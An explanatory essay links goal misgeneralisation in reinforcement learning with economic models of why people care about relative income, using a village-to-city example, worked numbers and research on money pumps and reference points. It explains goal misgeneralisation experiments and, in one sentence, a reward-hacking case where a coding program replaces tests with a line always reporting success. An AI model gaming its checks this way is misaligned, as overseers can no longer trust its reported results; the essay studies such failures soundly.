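# Apparently irrational preferences from rewards learned in a different environment

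## How can learning in one environment make later choices look irrational?

An agent (here a person, an animal or a trained computer program) chooses according to what it finds rewarding. Natural selection, upbringing or training shaped those rewards in an environment where rewarding things were usually also useful. When the environment changes, the agent may still find things rewarding that are no longer useful. It still pursues them competently, but its choices can look foolish or inconsistent to anyone who judges them by what is useful now. Economists encounter this problem when they try to explain why people care what their neighbours earn, and AI researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.

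Suppose a village has a few scarce goods, such as the best field, that go to whoever earns more than their neighbours. What a villager can get depends almost entirely on how far its income exceeds theirs. An agent that learns in this village comes to treat its own income minus its peers' income as its reward. It then moves to a city where shops sell everything at fixed prices, so twice the money buys twice the goods whatever anyone else earns.

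Two employers in the city make the agent offers. Job X pays 50,000 a year at a firm where its peers earn 25,000. Job Y pays 100,000 at a firm where its peers earn 200,000. Later, the agent gets two more offers with the same two salaries, but its peers at both firms earn 60,000.

| Offer | Own pay | Peers' pay | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job X | 50,000 | 25,000 | +25,000 |
| Job Y | 100,000 | 200,000 | −100,000 |
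| Later offer, lower salary | 50,000 | 60,000 | −10,000 |
| Later offer, higher salary | 100,000 | 60,000 | +40,000 |

The agent chooses X over Y, even though X gives it half the purchasing power. Economists have asked real people similar questions in surveys. In the village, X would have been the right choice, because a villager with 100,000 would have been outbid for the field by neighbours with 200,000. Between the later offers, the agent takes the 100,000. The peers' salary of 60,000 doesn't affect this choice, because it is the same at both firms and cancels out of the comparison, so the higher salary is always better by 50,000.

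Now suppose an observer records only the salaries and sees the agent choose 50,000 over 100,000, then 100,000 over 50,000. This is a preference reversal, in which the agent picks A over B in one setting and B over A in another, although the observer describes A and B the same way both times.

### Environment, reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has exact terms for the parts of this story. An environment consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the rules by which an action leads from one state to the next. A policy is the agent's way of acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. A reward is the signal that the agent's learning or planning treats as good in itself, and value is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state or an option.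 Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), write the value of a state s under a policy in the standard way:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over any randomness, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Value depends on the environment even when the reward does not. Suppose a different villager finds only grain rewarding. Being ahead of the neighbours brings this villager no grain today, so its reward is zero. But being ahead secures the field, which will yield grain worth 30,000 next year and nothing afterwards. With γ at 0.9, being ahead has a value of 0.9 × 30,000 = 27,000. In the city, being ahead secures nothing, so its value is zero, even though the villager likes grain as much as before.

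The intended reward is what a designer, or by analogy natural selection, was selecting for. In the example, it is the goods the agent obtains. A proxy is a variable that correlates with the intended reward in the training environment (the village) but may not in a new environment (the city). Dubey and colleagues draw this distinction between an "objective" reward, which defines the task, and a "subjective" reward, which the designer gives the agent to steer it towards the task. They take it from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which starts from a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life. The paper defines the best reward function as the one that gives an agent the highest average fitness over some range of environments. That function need not resemble fitness, and an agent can do better with a reward that differs from fitness than with one that copies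 it.

So a proxy isn't necessarily a mistake. A taste for being ahead may have been the best reward to give a villager. But if that reward's average performance was measured only across villages, we can't infer from it how well the reward will work in a city.

The forum post *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the reward signal used to train an agent is not, in general, what the trained agent goes on to pursue. The villager example assumes that the two are the same, but with a real system someone would have to check.

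### How a variable can come to matter

The story so far does not explain how the villager came to care about relative income, but this affects what the villager will do after a few years in the city.

Relative income could be a built-in reward. Singh and colleagues call a reward primary if evolution hard-wired it into an animal because it mattered for reproductive success, and they include curiosity and play along with food. Social status is another plausible candidate. *Some possible examples of misgeneralization of status* points out, from familiar behaviour rather than measurement, that many people make plans lasting years to pursue status itself, and not merely the sights and sounds that used to accompany it. If relative income is built in, living in the city will not correct the villager's preference, and each year in job X will still register as +25,000, as it would have at home.

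Relative income could instead have only a learned value, as it does for the villager who wants grain. Anything that reliably comes before a primary reward becomes somewhat rewarding itself, and psychologists call it a secondary reward. Singh and colleagues propose that built-in rewards capture what holds across all the environments in the range, while learned values capture what holds in the particular one where the agent lives. In their simulations, creatures need to eat but cannot eat while thirsty. This is true in every simulated world, so a built-in dislike of thirst is useful even though drinking adds nothing to fitness directly. Food and water are in different corners in different worlds, so each creature has to learn where they are.

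A villager who has learned to value a lead over their peers can unlearn it. In the city, such a lead is no longer followed by a field, so its value should fall, at a speed that depends on how the agent learns. Dubey and colleagues note that an agent that learns the worth of actions directly, without a model of its environment, must relearn them from fresh experience whenever the environment changes. An agent with a model could look at the price tags and recalculate. Until this villager has relearned or recalculated the value, they take job X, just as the villager with the built-in reward does.

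An observer may also wrongly infer that a person cares about relative income for its own sake. Reward learning means inferring a reward function from a person's choices, demonstrations or ratings, and it can mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables. Similarly, an assistant that watched our grain-loving villager in the village could conclude that the villager enjoys being ahead. In the city it would then recommend job X, even though the villager has already worked out that Y buys more grain. The error is the assistant's, because it mistook a value for a reward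 and carried it into an environment where the two differ.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that estimate a reward function from human behaviour, centrally assumes that the behaviour is rational. Other methods allow for random slips. But *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that if a systematic bias keeps someone from an option they would prefer, an observer who allows only for random noise may decide that they never liked it. The same paper adds that a handful of actions often fails to identify one set of preferences, because false beliefs and biases can explain them too. A single choice of X over Y fits a built-in reward and a learned value equally well, and it also fits a newcomer who hasn't noticed that city shops have fixed prices.

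### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour in training, so good performance there does not show which one the agent has learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) propose a formal test for this. They compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour in the new environment: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is a device running a fixed routine. They count the case as goal misgeneralisation if the agent scores badly on the intended reward but the goal-directed explanation gives its behaviour a higher probability on average. Their demonstrations use mazes and a video game, CoinRun, in which an agent trained to fetch a coin at the end of each level generally ignores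 the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

Langosco and colleagues also set out two conditions that are necessary for the failure. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in the new environment, and some proxy must be correlated with the intended reward in training but not afterwards. These conditions are weak, and they don't guarantee the failure, since the agent might still have learned the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it involves simpler features or because it gives feedback more often. Relative income in the village plausibly gives more frequent feedback, since a villager can compare itself with the neighbours every day, while the best field changes hands perhaps once in a generation.

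*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that shows how goal misgeneralisation differs from plain incompetence. In a simulated 3D world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, it learned to follow an expert partner that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent still steered skilfully past obstacles, but it followed its new partner from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralisation. It also leads to more penalties, because an agent that stands still or wanders at random collects few.

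Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, which Langosco and colleagues do not. They provisionally define an agent as capable of a task if it could do the task well after a little extra tuning. The villager seems to qualify, because it can read both contracts and do the subtraction, and picking the larger salary is if anything easier. A villager who took job X because it could not read the contracts would be incompetent.

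A wrongly specified reward is a different kind of fault, because the reward is given for the wrong thing. The December 2025 forum post *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and that can get a high score by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. The agent in the spheres example, by contrast, earned reward only for visiting the spheres in the right order.

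The villager is harder to classify than the sphere-follower because the label depends on who counts as the trainer. If natural selection favoured villagers who obtained goods, and this left them with a taste for being ahead, then it selected for the right thing and the taste misgeneralised. Langosco and colleagues use the same analogy, noting that people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Suppose instead that a programmer wrote "own income minus peers' income" into a job-hunting program and sold it in the city. The program would make the same choices as the villager, but most people would say that the programmer had specified the wrong reward.

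### What consistency requires

To go further and call the villager irrational, we need a standard of rationality. Rational choice theory, the formal account of preference that economists and philosophers share, mostly sets standards for how an agent's preferences fit together rather than for what the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) covers the small part of the theory that matters here.

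The agent should have a complete ranking, meaning that for any two options A and B, it considers A at least as good as B or B at least as good as A. It can rank two options equally, but it can't treat them as incomparable. People often lack a complete ranking without coming to any harm. For example, someone who knows which of five things she wants most doesn't need to rank the other four.

The ranking should also contain no cycles, such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C. The best-known argument against cycles is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she considers an improvement. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less, and would be willing to make the same trades again. The argument assumes that she would always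 pay something for the next swap, however much she has already paid, which critics have questioned. Whether anyone actually has cyclic preferences is a separate question.

Finally, adding an irrelevant option should not change how the agent ranks the existing ones. The usual formal version, property α, is about removing options. Let C(S) be the set of options the agent chooses from a set S. If T is a subset of S, and X is in both T and C(S), then X must also be in C(T). For example, a diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and beef should not switch to chicken on hearing that the beef has run out.

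The villager satisfies all of these conditions. Its learned reward assigns each job a single number, given the job's pay and the peers' pay. Any two numbers can be compared, their order is never circular, and job X keeps its value of +25,000 when a third offer arrives, as long as that offer doesn't change whom the villager regards as its peers. The data in the observer's notebook are inconsistent because no ranking based on salary alone can put 50,000 both strictly above and strictly below 100,000.

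Property α has counterexamples of the same sort. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her behaviour breaks the rule if her first choice is described as one between an apple and nothing, but it makes sense once the description includes the fact that the apple was the last piece of fruit. Neumann (2007) makes much the same point in *Choosing and Describing* about a cake-eater who always picks the next-to-largest slice. The reversal appears only when the description omits what the choice was based on.

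The economist Amartya Sen, who came up with the cake-eater, drew a stronger conclusion in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argues that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The villager chose correctly both times if its objective was relative income, but if its objective was purchasing power, it chose correctly only once and gave up 50,000 a year the other time. The conditions on ranking do not help to decide between these verdicts, because an agent that took the 100,000 both times would also satisfy them, and could buy twice as much as the villager can in job X.

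## Why would an agent come to find relative income rewarding?

In the village example, earning more than the neighbours mattered because it secured the best field. Relative income could also matter for other reasons. A neighbour's income may be evidence about conditions that affect everyone. Comparing incomes may help an agent with a limited range of feelings tell a good choice from a slightly worse one, or push a learner to look for something better. These explanations give different predictions about what the villager will do in the city and for how long.

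### Competing for things that are not for sale

*Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth into Economic Models* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1995) shows that people who ultimately care only about what they consume may still compete over who is richer. In its model, men and women pair off and share everything they have. Each man starts with a fixed amount of one good, from 0 units for the poorest man to 1 unit for the richest. Women produce a second good by working, and some are more productive than others. Everyone wants the richest partner they can get, so the richest man pairs with the woman who produces the most, the man in the middle with the woman in the middle, and so on.

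Suppose a woman produces a units of output for each unit of effort l. She chooses l to maximise

u(al) − v(l) + m(al)

Here u(al) is her benefit from her own output, v(l) is the cost of her effort, and m(al) is the amount her partner brings. Because the men's amounts run evenly from 0 to 1, m(al) is also the fraction of women who produce less than she does. If she outproduces three-quarters of them, her partner has 0.75 units. At her best level of effort,

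a[u′(al) + m′(al)] = v′(l)

The term u′ is the benefit of consuming a little more of her own output, and m′ is how much wealthier a partner she gets by overtaking a few more women. The formula includes no reward for status, yet she works harder than she would for her own output alone. An observer who did not know how couples form might conclude that she enjoys outdoing other women.

The women compete harder when their outputs are closer together. In an example that Cole and colleagues solve exactly, each woman works 1 + g times as hard as she would without the competition, where g(1 + g) = 1/A² and A scales the productivity of all the women at once. If A² is 1/2, then g is 1 and everyone works twice as hard as they would without competition. If A² rises to 4/3, then g falls to 1/2 and everyone works only one and a half times as hard as that baseline. Higher productivity spreads the women's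 outputs further apart, so an extra unit of output overtakes fewer rivals. If only one woman's productivity rises, her rivals' outputs don't spread out in this way, and she increases her effort by more than she would if everyone's productivity rose.

The competition can also be wasteful. In a second version of the model, men see only how much a woman destroys, not how much she has produced. This destruction stands in for spending on expensive watches or shoes. Richer women destroy more because a given loss hurts them less. In the worked example, if the richest woman has 2.7 times as much as the poorest, she destroys about 43% of what she has. If she has only about 10% more than the poorest, she destroys about 61%, because so many other women have nearly as much.

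This argument depends on partners not having a price. Cole and colleagues point out that if people could buy everything they care about, including partners, other people's incomes wouldn't affect how well off they were, given their own income and the prices. They contrast their model with an ordinary land market, where the buyer of the best plot gives up money for it. In their model, the woman with the richest partner also keeps her own wealth. Land would work the same way only if someone gave the best plots away to the richest people, which is roughly what happens in our village. They give club memberships, seats on charity boards and invitations to parties as modern examples.

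Relative income has value for these agents but is not a reward, as was the case for the villager who wanted only grain. If all the men had the same amount, a woman would gain nothing from overtaking anyone and would go back to working only as much as her own consumption justifies.

In a real city, unlike the one in our example, access to some things, such as partners or places in clubs, may depend on rank. Even then, job X makes sense only if the villager is competing with its colleagues for them. If it is competing with the whole city, earning 100,000 puts it further ahead than earning 50,000, even though it would outrank its colleagues in job X.

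### What a neighbour's wealth reveals

The women in this model know exactly how output leads to a richer partner, so they don't need a taste for being ahead. Most animals, and most people, know much less about how their actions affect their survival and reproduction, so natural selection can favor built-in rewards for intermediate steps toward them.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm, and the individual to a manager who knows more about local conditions. The owner leaves decisions to the manager but chooses what to pay for. Rewarding only offspring would work badly, because an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the reverse odds. An individual who tries each once, picks whichever produced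 more, and tosses a coin after a tie will choose B a third of the time. An individual born with a taste for A always chooses correctly, because that taste reflects the results of many ancestors.

Samuelson (2004), in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, models agents who have incomplete information about their environment. He finds that natural selection would compensate for this by making their satisfaction depend on how much others consume. The agents then tend to imitate others' consumption, even though only their own consumption matters for their success.

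A simplified example, which is not Samuelson's own model, shows how this could work. Each morning a forager decides whether to search for food. Searching uses 4 units of energy. She finds 10 units in a good season and nothing in a bad one. 30% of seasons are good, and she can't observe the season directly. With no other information, she would lose 1 unit on average by searching (0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1), so she should stay at home.

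But she can see her neighbour, who is well fed with probability 0.8 in a good season and 0.2 in a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the season is good, given a well-fed neighbour, is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Searching now yields an average of about 2.3 units, so she should go. If the neighbour looks hungry, the probability of a good season falls to about 0.10, and she should stay at home.

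Now suppose the forager cannot do this calculation and always puts the chance of a good season at 30%. Natural selection could produce the same behaviour by making her feel a discomfort equivalent to losing 2 units whenever she stays home while her neighbour eats better than she does. When her neighbour is well fed, she compares −1 for searching with −2 for staying, and goes out. When her neighbour is hungry, she compares −1 with 0, and stays. She gains 0.88 units a day on average, although she knows nothing about seasons and simply dislikes having less than her neighbour.

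If she moves somewhere her neighbours live on wages, and are well fed in 80% of good seasons and 80% of bad ones, she can no longer learn anything about the season from their condition. She still goes out whenever she sees them eating, and loses one unit on average each time. A forager who used Bayes' rule and knew how her new neighbours lived would ignore them.

Better information only partly helps the envious forager. Suppose she gets a reliable forecast of the chance of a good season. Without the discomfort, she would search whenever the chance was above 40%, but seeing a well-fed neighbour lowers that threshold to 20%. The discomfort therefore changes her decision for the worse only when the forecast is between 20% and 40%.

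### How strong should a built-in reward be?

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, study how strong a reward of this kind should be. In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option such as a meal. Let Δ be the true difference that accepting makes to the agent's probability of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, and let δ be the agent's own estimate of that difference. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success and a built-in reward of y for the act of accepting, so it accepts whenever y + δ is above zero. The best y satisfies

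E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

This condition makes the agent indifferent exactly when a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would be. If the agent already judges close cases correctly, the best y is zero, and rewarding success alone is enough. If it misjudges them, y corrects for the error. Errors in clear-cut cases don't matter, because a small reward would not change those decisions.

Suppose the true difference is on average a + bδ, where δ is the agent's estimate and b is how much the true difference changes, on average, for each unit change in δ. The best reward is then a/b. If a is 0.1, the best reward is 0.1 when the agent's estimates are reliable (b = 1) and 0.4 when b is 0.25. The less reliable an agent's beliefs are, the more the reward should override them. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people find it hard to go more than a few seconds without blinking.

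They use the model to explain why an unchosen option can make someone feel worse. A hunter may know a good deal about the dangers of today's hunt but is a poor judge of whether to eat a steak that is already there, because a famine can follow many years of plenty. With the figures above, the hunter needs a push of 0.1 to hunt and 0.4 to eat the available steak. Selection can't give eating steak a separate reward for every situation, but the sight and smell of a steak reliably distinguish these two. So it can attach a reward of 0.1 to eating steak and −0.3 to leaving a visible steak uneaten. The push to hunt is then 0.1, and the push to eat the available steak is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4.

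An agent built like this may avoid a restaurant because steak is on the menu, even though it would have turned the steak down. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this inner conflict improved choices in the environment where it evolved, so it is not merely a leftover from an earlier environment.

Their model has no neighbours, so it supports the case about relative income only indirectly. A neighbour's new car is like the visible steak if seeing it makes a person dissatisfied with going without. But selection would favour that dissatisfaction only if the neighbour's possessions carried information about what the person could or should have, and we need an argument like Samuelson's to show that they did.

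### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, explain peer comparison without assuming that higher rank brings any benefit. They treat happiness as a tool for choosing between actions. An agent's output y, such as fruit, depends partly on its action, such as which tree it climbs, and partly on luck. The output produces a level of happiness V(y), and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected happiness.

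Rayo and Becker assume two limits on happiness. It can't go below 0 or above 1, because a body can produce only so much emotion. If the expected happiness of two actions differs by no more than a small amount ε, the agent can't tell which is better and may pick either. They then look for the happiness function V that leads the agent to collect the most fruit, assuming that natural selection favours agents who collect more.

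Let f(y | best) be the distribution of output from the best action, and f(y | worse) the distribution from the worst action that the agent still confuses with it. The best V makes the difference in expected happiness as large as possible:

∫ V(y) [ f(y | best) − f(y | worse) ] dy

To do that, V should be 1 for outputs that the best action makes more likely and 0 for outputs that the worse action makes more likely. When luck roughly follows a bell curve, V becomes a step function, with full happiness above a cut-off and none below. As ε shrinks, the cut-off approaches the average output of the best available action.

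An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose the best tree yields 10 fruit on average and the next best yields 9, both with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rose in a straight line from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruit, the expected happiness from the two trees would differ by only 0.01. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 fruit, the better tree would clear the cut-off about 60% of the time and the other about 40%, so expected happiness would differ by about 0.20. An agent that can't perceive differences below 0.05 would notice only the second difference.

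If the agent moves to a richer forest, where the best trees yield 50 and 49, a cut-off at 9.5 is useless because both trees always exceed it, so the cut-off has to move to 49.5. Rayo and Becker compare this to the pupil of an eye, which opens in the dark so that small differences in brightness remain visible.

The cut-off, or reference point, should follow whatever best predicts the output of a good choice. If conditions change slowly, the best predictor is the agent's own last output, so the agent gets used to its past success. If conditions vary from one period to the next but affect everyone alike, the best predictor is its peers' current output. Their average shows how good conditions are, and subtracting it from the agent's output leaves a cleaner measure of how well the agent chose. Firms do something similar when they pay salespeople for their sales relative to colleagues', so that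 a recession does not hide who worked well.

A step function is cruder than the villager's reward, but Rayo and Becker also consider agents for whom extreme feelings are penalized instead of impossible. If the penalty rises with the square of the distance from a neutral mood, happiness rises linearly with the difference between output and the reference point. When the reference point is the peers' average, happiness depends on own income minus peers' average income, which is the reward we assumed for the villager.

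This reward does no harm to an agent that can't choose its peers. The peers' income cancels out, as in the later pair of job offers, so an agent in the forest that compares itself with its neighbours still picks the better tree, and does so more reliably. Jobs X and Y cause trouble because they come with different peers, so the agent uses a measure that works within one group to choose between groups. Rayo and Becker did not model that choice, and they knew of no satisfactory formal model of how people come to have a particular reference group.

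When habits and peer comparison operate together, and differences between people tend to persist, the model gives a reference point of

own income last year + peers' income this year − peers' income last year

Suppose the villager earned the same as its neighbours before it left. In its first year in the city, this formula gives a reference point of 25,000 in job X and 200,000 in job Y, so the rewards are +25,000 and −100,000, as before. In the second year, the reference points equal the villager's income, 50,000 in X and 100,000 in Y, so the reward is zero in both jobs. A villager who chose X is rewarded for being ahead only in the first year, but has half the purchasing power it would have had in Y for as long as it stays. So relative income can be a built-in reward without giving lasting satisfaction.

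The weakest part of the argument is probably the two limits, which Rayo and Becker take as given. They suggest that a wider emotional range or finer perception would make the body use more energy, but do not estimate how much. Robson and Robalino offer some support by arguing that neural activity is always noisy and that a noisy measure of utility should adapt to its circumstances.

### Comparison can speed up learning

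Dubey and colleagues argue that comparison could be useful even to an agent without these limits, because it improves learning. They simulated simple reinforcement learning agents whose subjective reward at each step was

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward from the task, Q is the agent's current estimate of what its action is worth, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers supplied. The second term compares the reward with what the agent expected, and the third compares it with the aspiration. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that led to the most objective reward in each kind of environment.

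Most of the environments were small grids with walls, where an agent earned 1 point for each step it spent on a square with food. The table gives the average total objective reward across 100 grids, each 7 by 7 squares.

| Environment | Objective reward only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 772 | 757 |
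| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

A corridor of four squares, with food on the last, shows why comparison helped. An agent that learns only from objective reward gets nothing on the first three squares, so it has no reason to prefer new squares to old ones and wanders until it happens on the food. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 gets −0.95 for each visit to an empty square. It soon values visited squares less than unvisited ones, so it moves forward.

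Comparison also helped when the food moved. Staying at the food forever is worth about 100 to the agent without an aspiration and about 5 to the agent with an aspiration of 0.95. When the food disappears, the first agent takes a long time to lower its estimate, so it keeps waiting on the empty square. The second agent becomes dissatisfied almost at once and leaves.

Agents did worse when their aspiration was too high. On larger grids of 13 by 13 squares, where food was harder to reach, agents that used comparison alone collected about 103 points, against about 130 for agents that also used expectations. Some comparison-only agents learned to take needlessly long routes to the food. Reaching the food sent them back to squares they had come to value very negatively, so they put it off. When Dubey and colleagues lowered the aspiration by 10% halfway through the agents' lives in a simplified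 version of this grid, the problem went away.

In another set of simulations, the agents repeatedly chose among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were clearly different, comparing payoffs with a fixed aspiration raised the agents' total payoff from 4,384 to 4,649. When the options were nearly the same, the total stayed about the same (4,786 against 4,792), but the agents' subjective rewards were much lower. When the payoffs kept drifting, a fixed aspiration reduced the total from about 32,200 to 30,900. An aspiration that rose at every step increased it to about 34,600, while the agents' subjective rewards kept falling.

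So comparison can help a simple learner, though it isn't necessarily the best way to explore. In the test with clearly different options, a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each option scored 4,876, while the best agent with a changing aspiration scored 4,796. The standard algorithm did worse than comparison after the payoffs changed suddenly, but it wasn't designed for such changes.

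The simulations are weaker evidence about relative income than about aspirations in general, because none of the agents had peers. Dubey and colleagues suggest that an agent might get its aspiration from peers, but they did not simulate this. If an agent can go on collecting rewards indefinitely, subtracting one fixed number from every reward lowers the long-run value of every option equally. This changes how quickly the agent learns, but not which option is best. A villager who arrived with a fixed aspiration would therefore learn to prefer job Y. It would prefer job X only if its aspiration rose or fell with its colleagues' pay.

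### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares what the explanations imply when circumstances change. It assumes that neighbours' incomes remain visible throughout and, for the learning explanation, that aspirations come from peers.

| Explanation | Rank stops allocating goods | The agent gets better information | The reference group changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition (Cole and colleagues) | Concern ends once the agent understands the change | No change while rank still wins something | Only rivals for the same goods matter |
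| Information (Samuelson) | No change if neighbours' consumption is still informative | A reasoning agent stops caring; a built-in concern still affects close choices | People who face the same conditions should matter most |
| Measurement (Rayo and Becker) | No change | Peers matter less if the reference point can reflect shared conditions directly | Happiness shifts, then returns to its usual level |
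| Learning (Dubey and colleagues) | No change | Comparison stops improving choices, but dissatisfaction may continue | Richer peers encourage exploration, until the aspiration is too high |

The clearest test of the competition explanation is to remove whatever an agent gains from higher rank and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent still cares about relative income after long experience of that world, its concern can't depend on competition for goods. The experience must be long because a learned value can take time to fade. The competition explanation also implies that people will work harder when their rivals' incomes are close to their own, and the other three explanations give no reason to expect this.

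Another test is how people react when a neighbour wins the lottery. If the richest person gets the best field, the neighbour is now a stronger rival, wherever the money came from. But an agent that uses its neighbours only as evidence should ignore the win, because it carries no information about the season or about how well anyone else has chosen. The test is less decisive if the concern with relative income is built in, because a forager who feels uncomfortable whenever her neighbour eats better than she does will feel the same whether the food came from a good harvest or a lottery win.

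Timing helps to identify the measurement explanation. Suppose two people have the same steady income and equally rich neighbours, but one has always been poorer than the neighbours and the other fell behind them last year. According to Rayo and Becker's formula, the first person should be happier, because a rise in neighbours' income hurts only when it happens. A survey that records only current incomes could not be used to tell these two histories apart.

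How people respond to their dissatisfaction can also help explain why their neighbours' wealth affects them. If they treat that wealth as evidence about the environment, they should copy what their neighbours do. If it raises their aspirations, they should try unfamiliar options, whether or not any neighbour has tried them, and do so most when they still have much to learn.

More than one explanation may be correct. Rayo and Becker note that if relative success brought direct advantages, selection would favour a concern for it for that reason alone, and better measurement would be an additional benefit. A person might therefore stop competing for a field that is no longer available and still feel worse when a neighbour gets a raise.

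## Which choices are inconsistent, and which only look so?

An observer in a new environment sees only an agent's choices, whatever made the agent care about relative income. Those choices may look irrational for any of three reasons.

The agent may rank its options consistently but by a variable that is no longer useful, like the villager who takes job X over job Y.

The observer may have left something out of the description. The villager's choices look like a reversal only if the observer doesn't record what the villager's peers are paid.

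An agent is inconsistent only if no ranking fits its choices even when the observer describes the options fully. The villager is not such an agent.

Hudík, in *When x Becomes x′*, gives a way to check whether an observer has left something out. Two options are the same for a person if they match on every characteristic that the person pays attention to. Write each option as a list of characteristics, and let R be a matrix with 1 on the diagonal for each characteristic that counts and 0 for each one that doesn't. Options x′ and x″ are the same when

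x′R = x″R

The observer with the notebook has a 1 for pay and a 0 for peers' pay, so 50,000 among peers on 25,000 and 50,000 among peers on 60,000 both reduce to (50,000, 0) and look like the same job. The villager has a 1 for both, so the villager sees two different jobs, and choosing differently between them is not a reversal of preference.

### A genuine cycle

An agent that learned a slightly different rule can be truly inconsistent. Suppose that in training, the peers' incomes at any two jobs were either equal or at least 20 apart (all figures are in thousands). The agent learned to take the job with the higher pay if the peers' incomes were less than 20 apart, and otherwise the job with the higher relative income. When peers earn the same at both jobs, the job with the higher pay also has the higher relative income. The agent therefore always chose the higher relative income in training,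 and nobody watching could have distinguished it from the villager.

It then gets three offers in a new environment.

| Job | Own pay | Peers' pay | Relative income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| B | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The peers' incomes differ by 15 between A and B, so the agent chooses B for its higher pay. They also differ by 15 between B and C, so it chooses C over B. But they differ by 30 between A and C, so it compares relative incomes and chooses A. The villager would have ranked A above B and B above C.

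Now suppose the agent has job A, and a recruiter charges 1 for each switch. The agent pays to move to B, then to C, then back to A. It now has the job it started with and is 3 poorer. This is a money pump, and the agent's rule gives it no reason to stop after one round.

Even if nobody charges a fee, the cycle lets whoever sets the order of comparisons decide which job the agent takes. Suppose the agent compares two of the jobs and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up with B.

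The villager can't be pumped this way, but it loses far more. The cycling agent loses 3 in each round of the pump, and only if somebody offers the right swaps, while the villager loses 50 every year by taking X over Y. An agent can be perfectly consistent and still do badly, so a test that checks only for cycles would miss the larger mistake.

A list of trades can also look like a money pump when it isn't one. Suppose the villager pays 1 to leave job Y for job X. Later, the peers at both salaries earn 60, and the villager pays 1 to go back to the higher salary. Then its new peers get a raise to 200, so it is back in a job like Y and 2 poorer. But each payment raised its learned reward, the first by 125 and the second by 50. Unlike in the real pump, where the jobs stay the same throughout, the villager's position got worse only when its peers got their raise, which it did not choose.

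### Why a stored number cannot produce a cycle

An agent that stores one fixed number for each job and always takes the job with the higher number cannot have circular preferences. If it takes B over A and C over B, then C has a higher number than A, so it must also take C over A. Each switch it pays for moves it to a job with a higher number, so no series of switches can lead back to the first job. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that this holds however the agent arrived at the numbers. The villager's relative income is one such number.

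The cycling agent has no such number for each job. It looks at the differences between two jobs, and switches if

(difference in own pay) − φ(difference in peers' pay) > 0

where φ(d) is 0 if d is between −20 and 20, and d otherwise. For a move from A to B this gives 10 − 0 = 10, and the same for a move from B to C. For a move from A to C it gives 20 − 30 = −10, so the agent prefers A. On each of the small moves it ignores a rise of 15 in its peers' pay. Together these rises come to 30, which it does count when it compares A with C directly.

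Tversky describes a car buyer who makes the same mistake. The basic model costs $2,089. The buyer adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, since each seems cheap next to the price of a car. After more additions the price is $2,593. The buyer may then look at the basic model again and decide that the extras together aren't worth $504.

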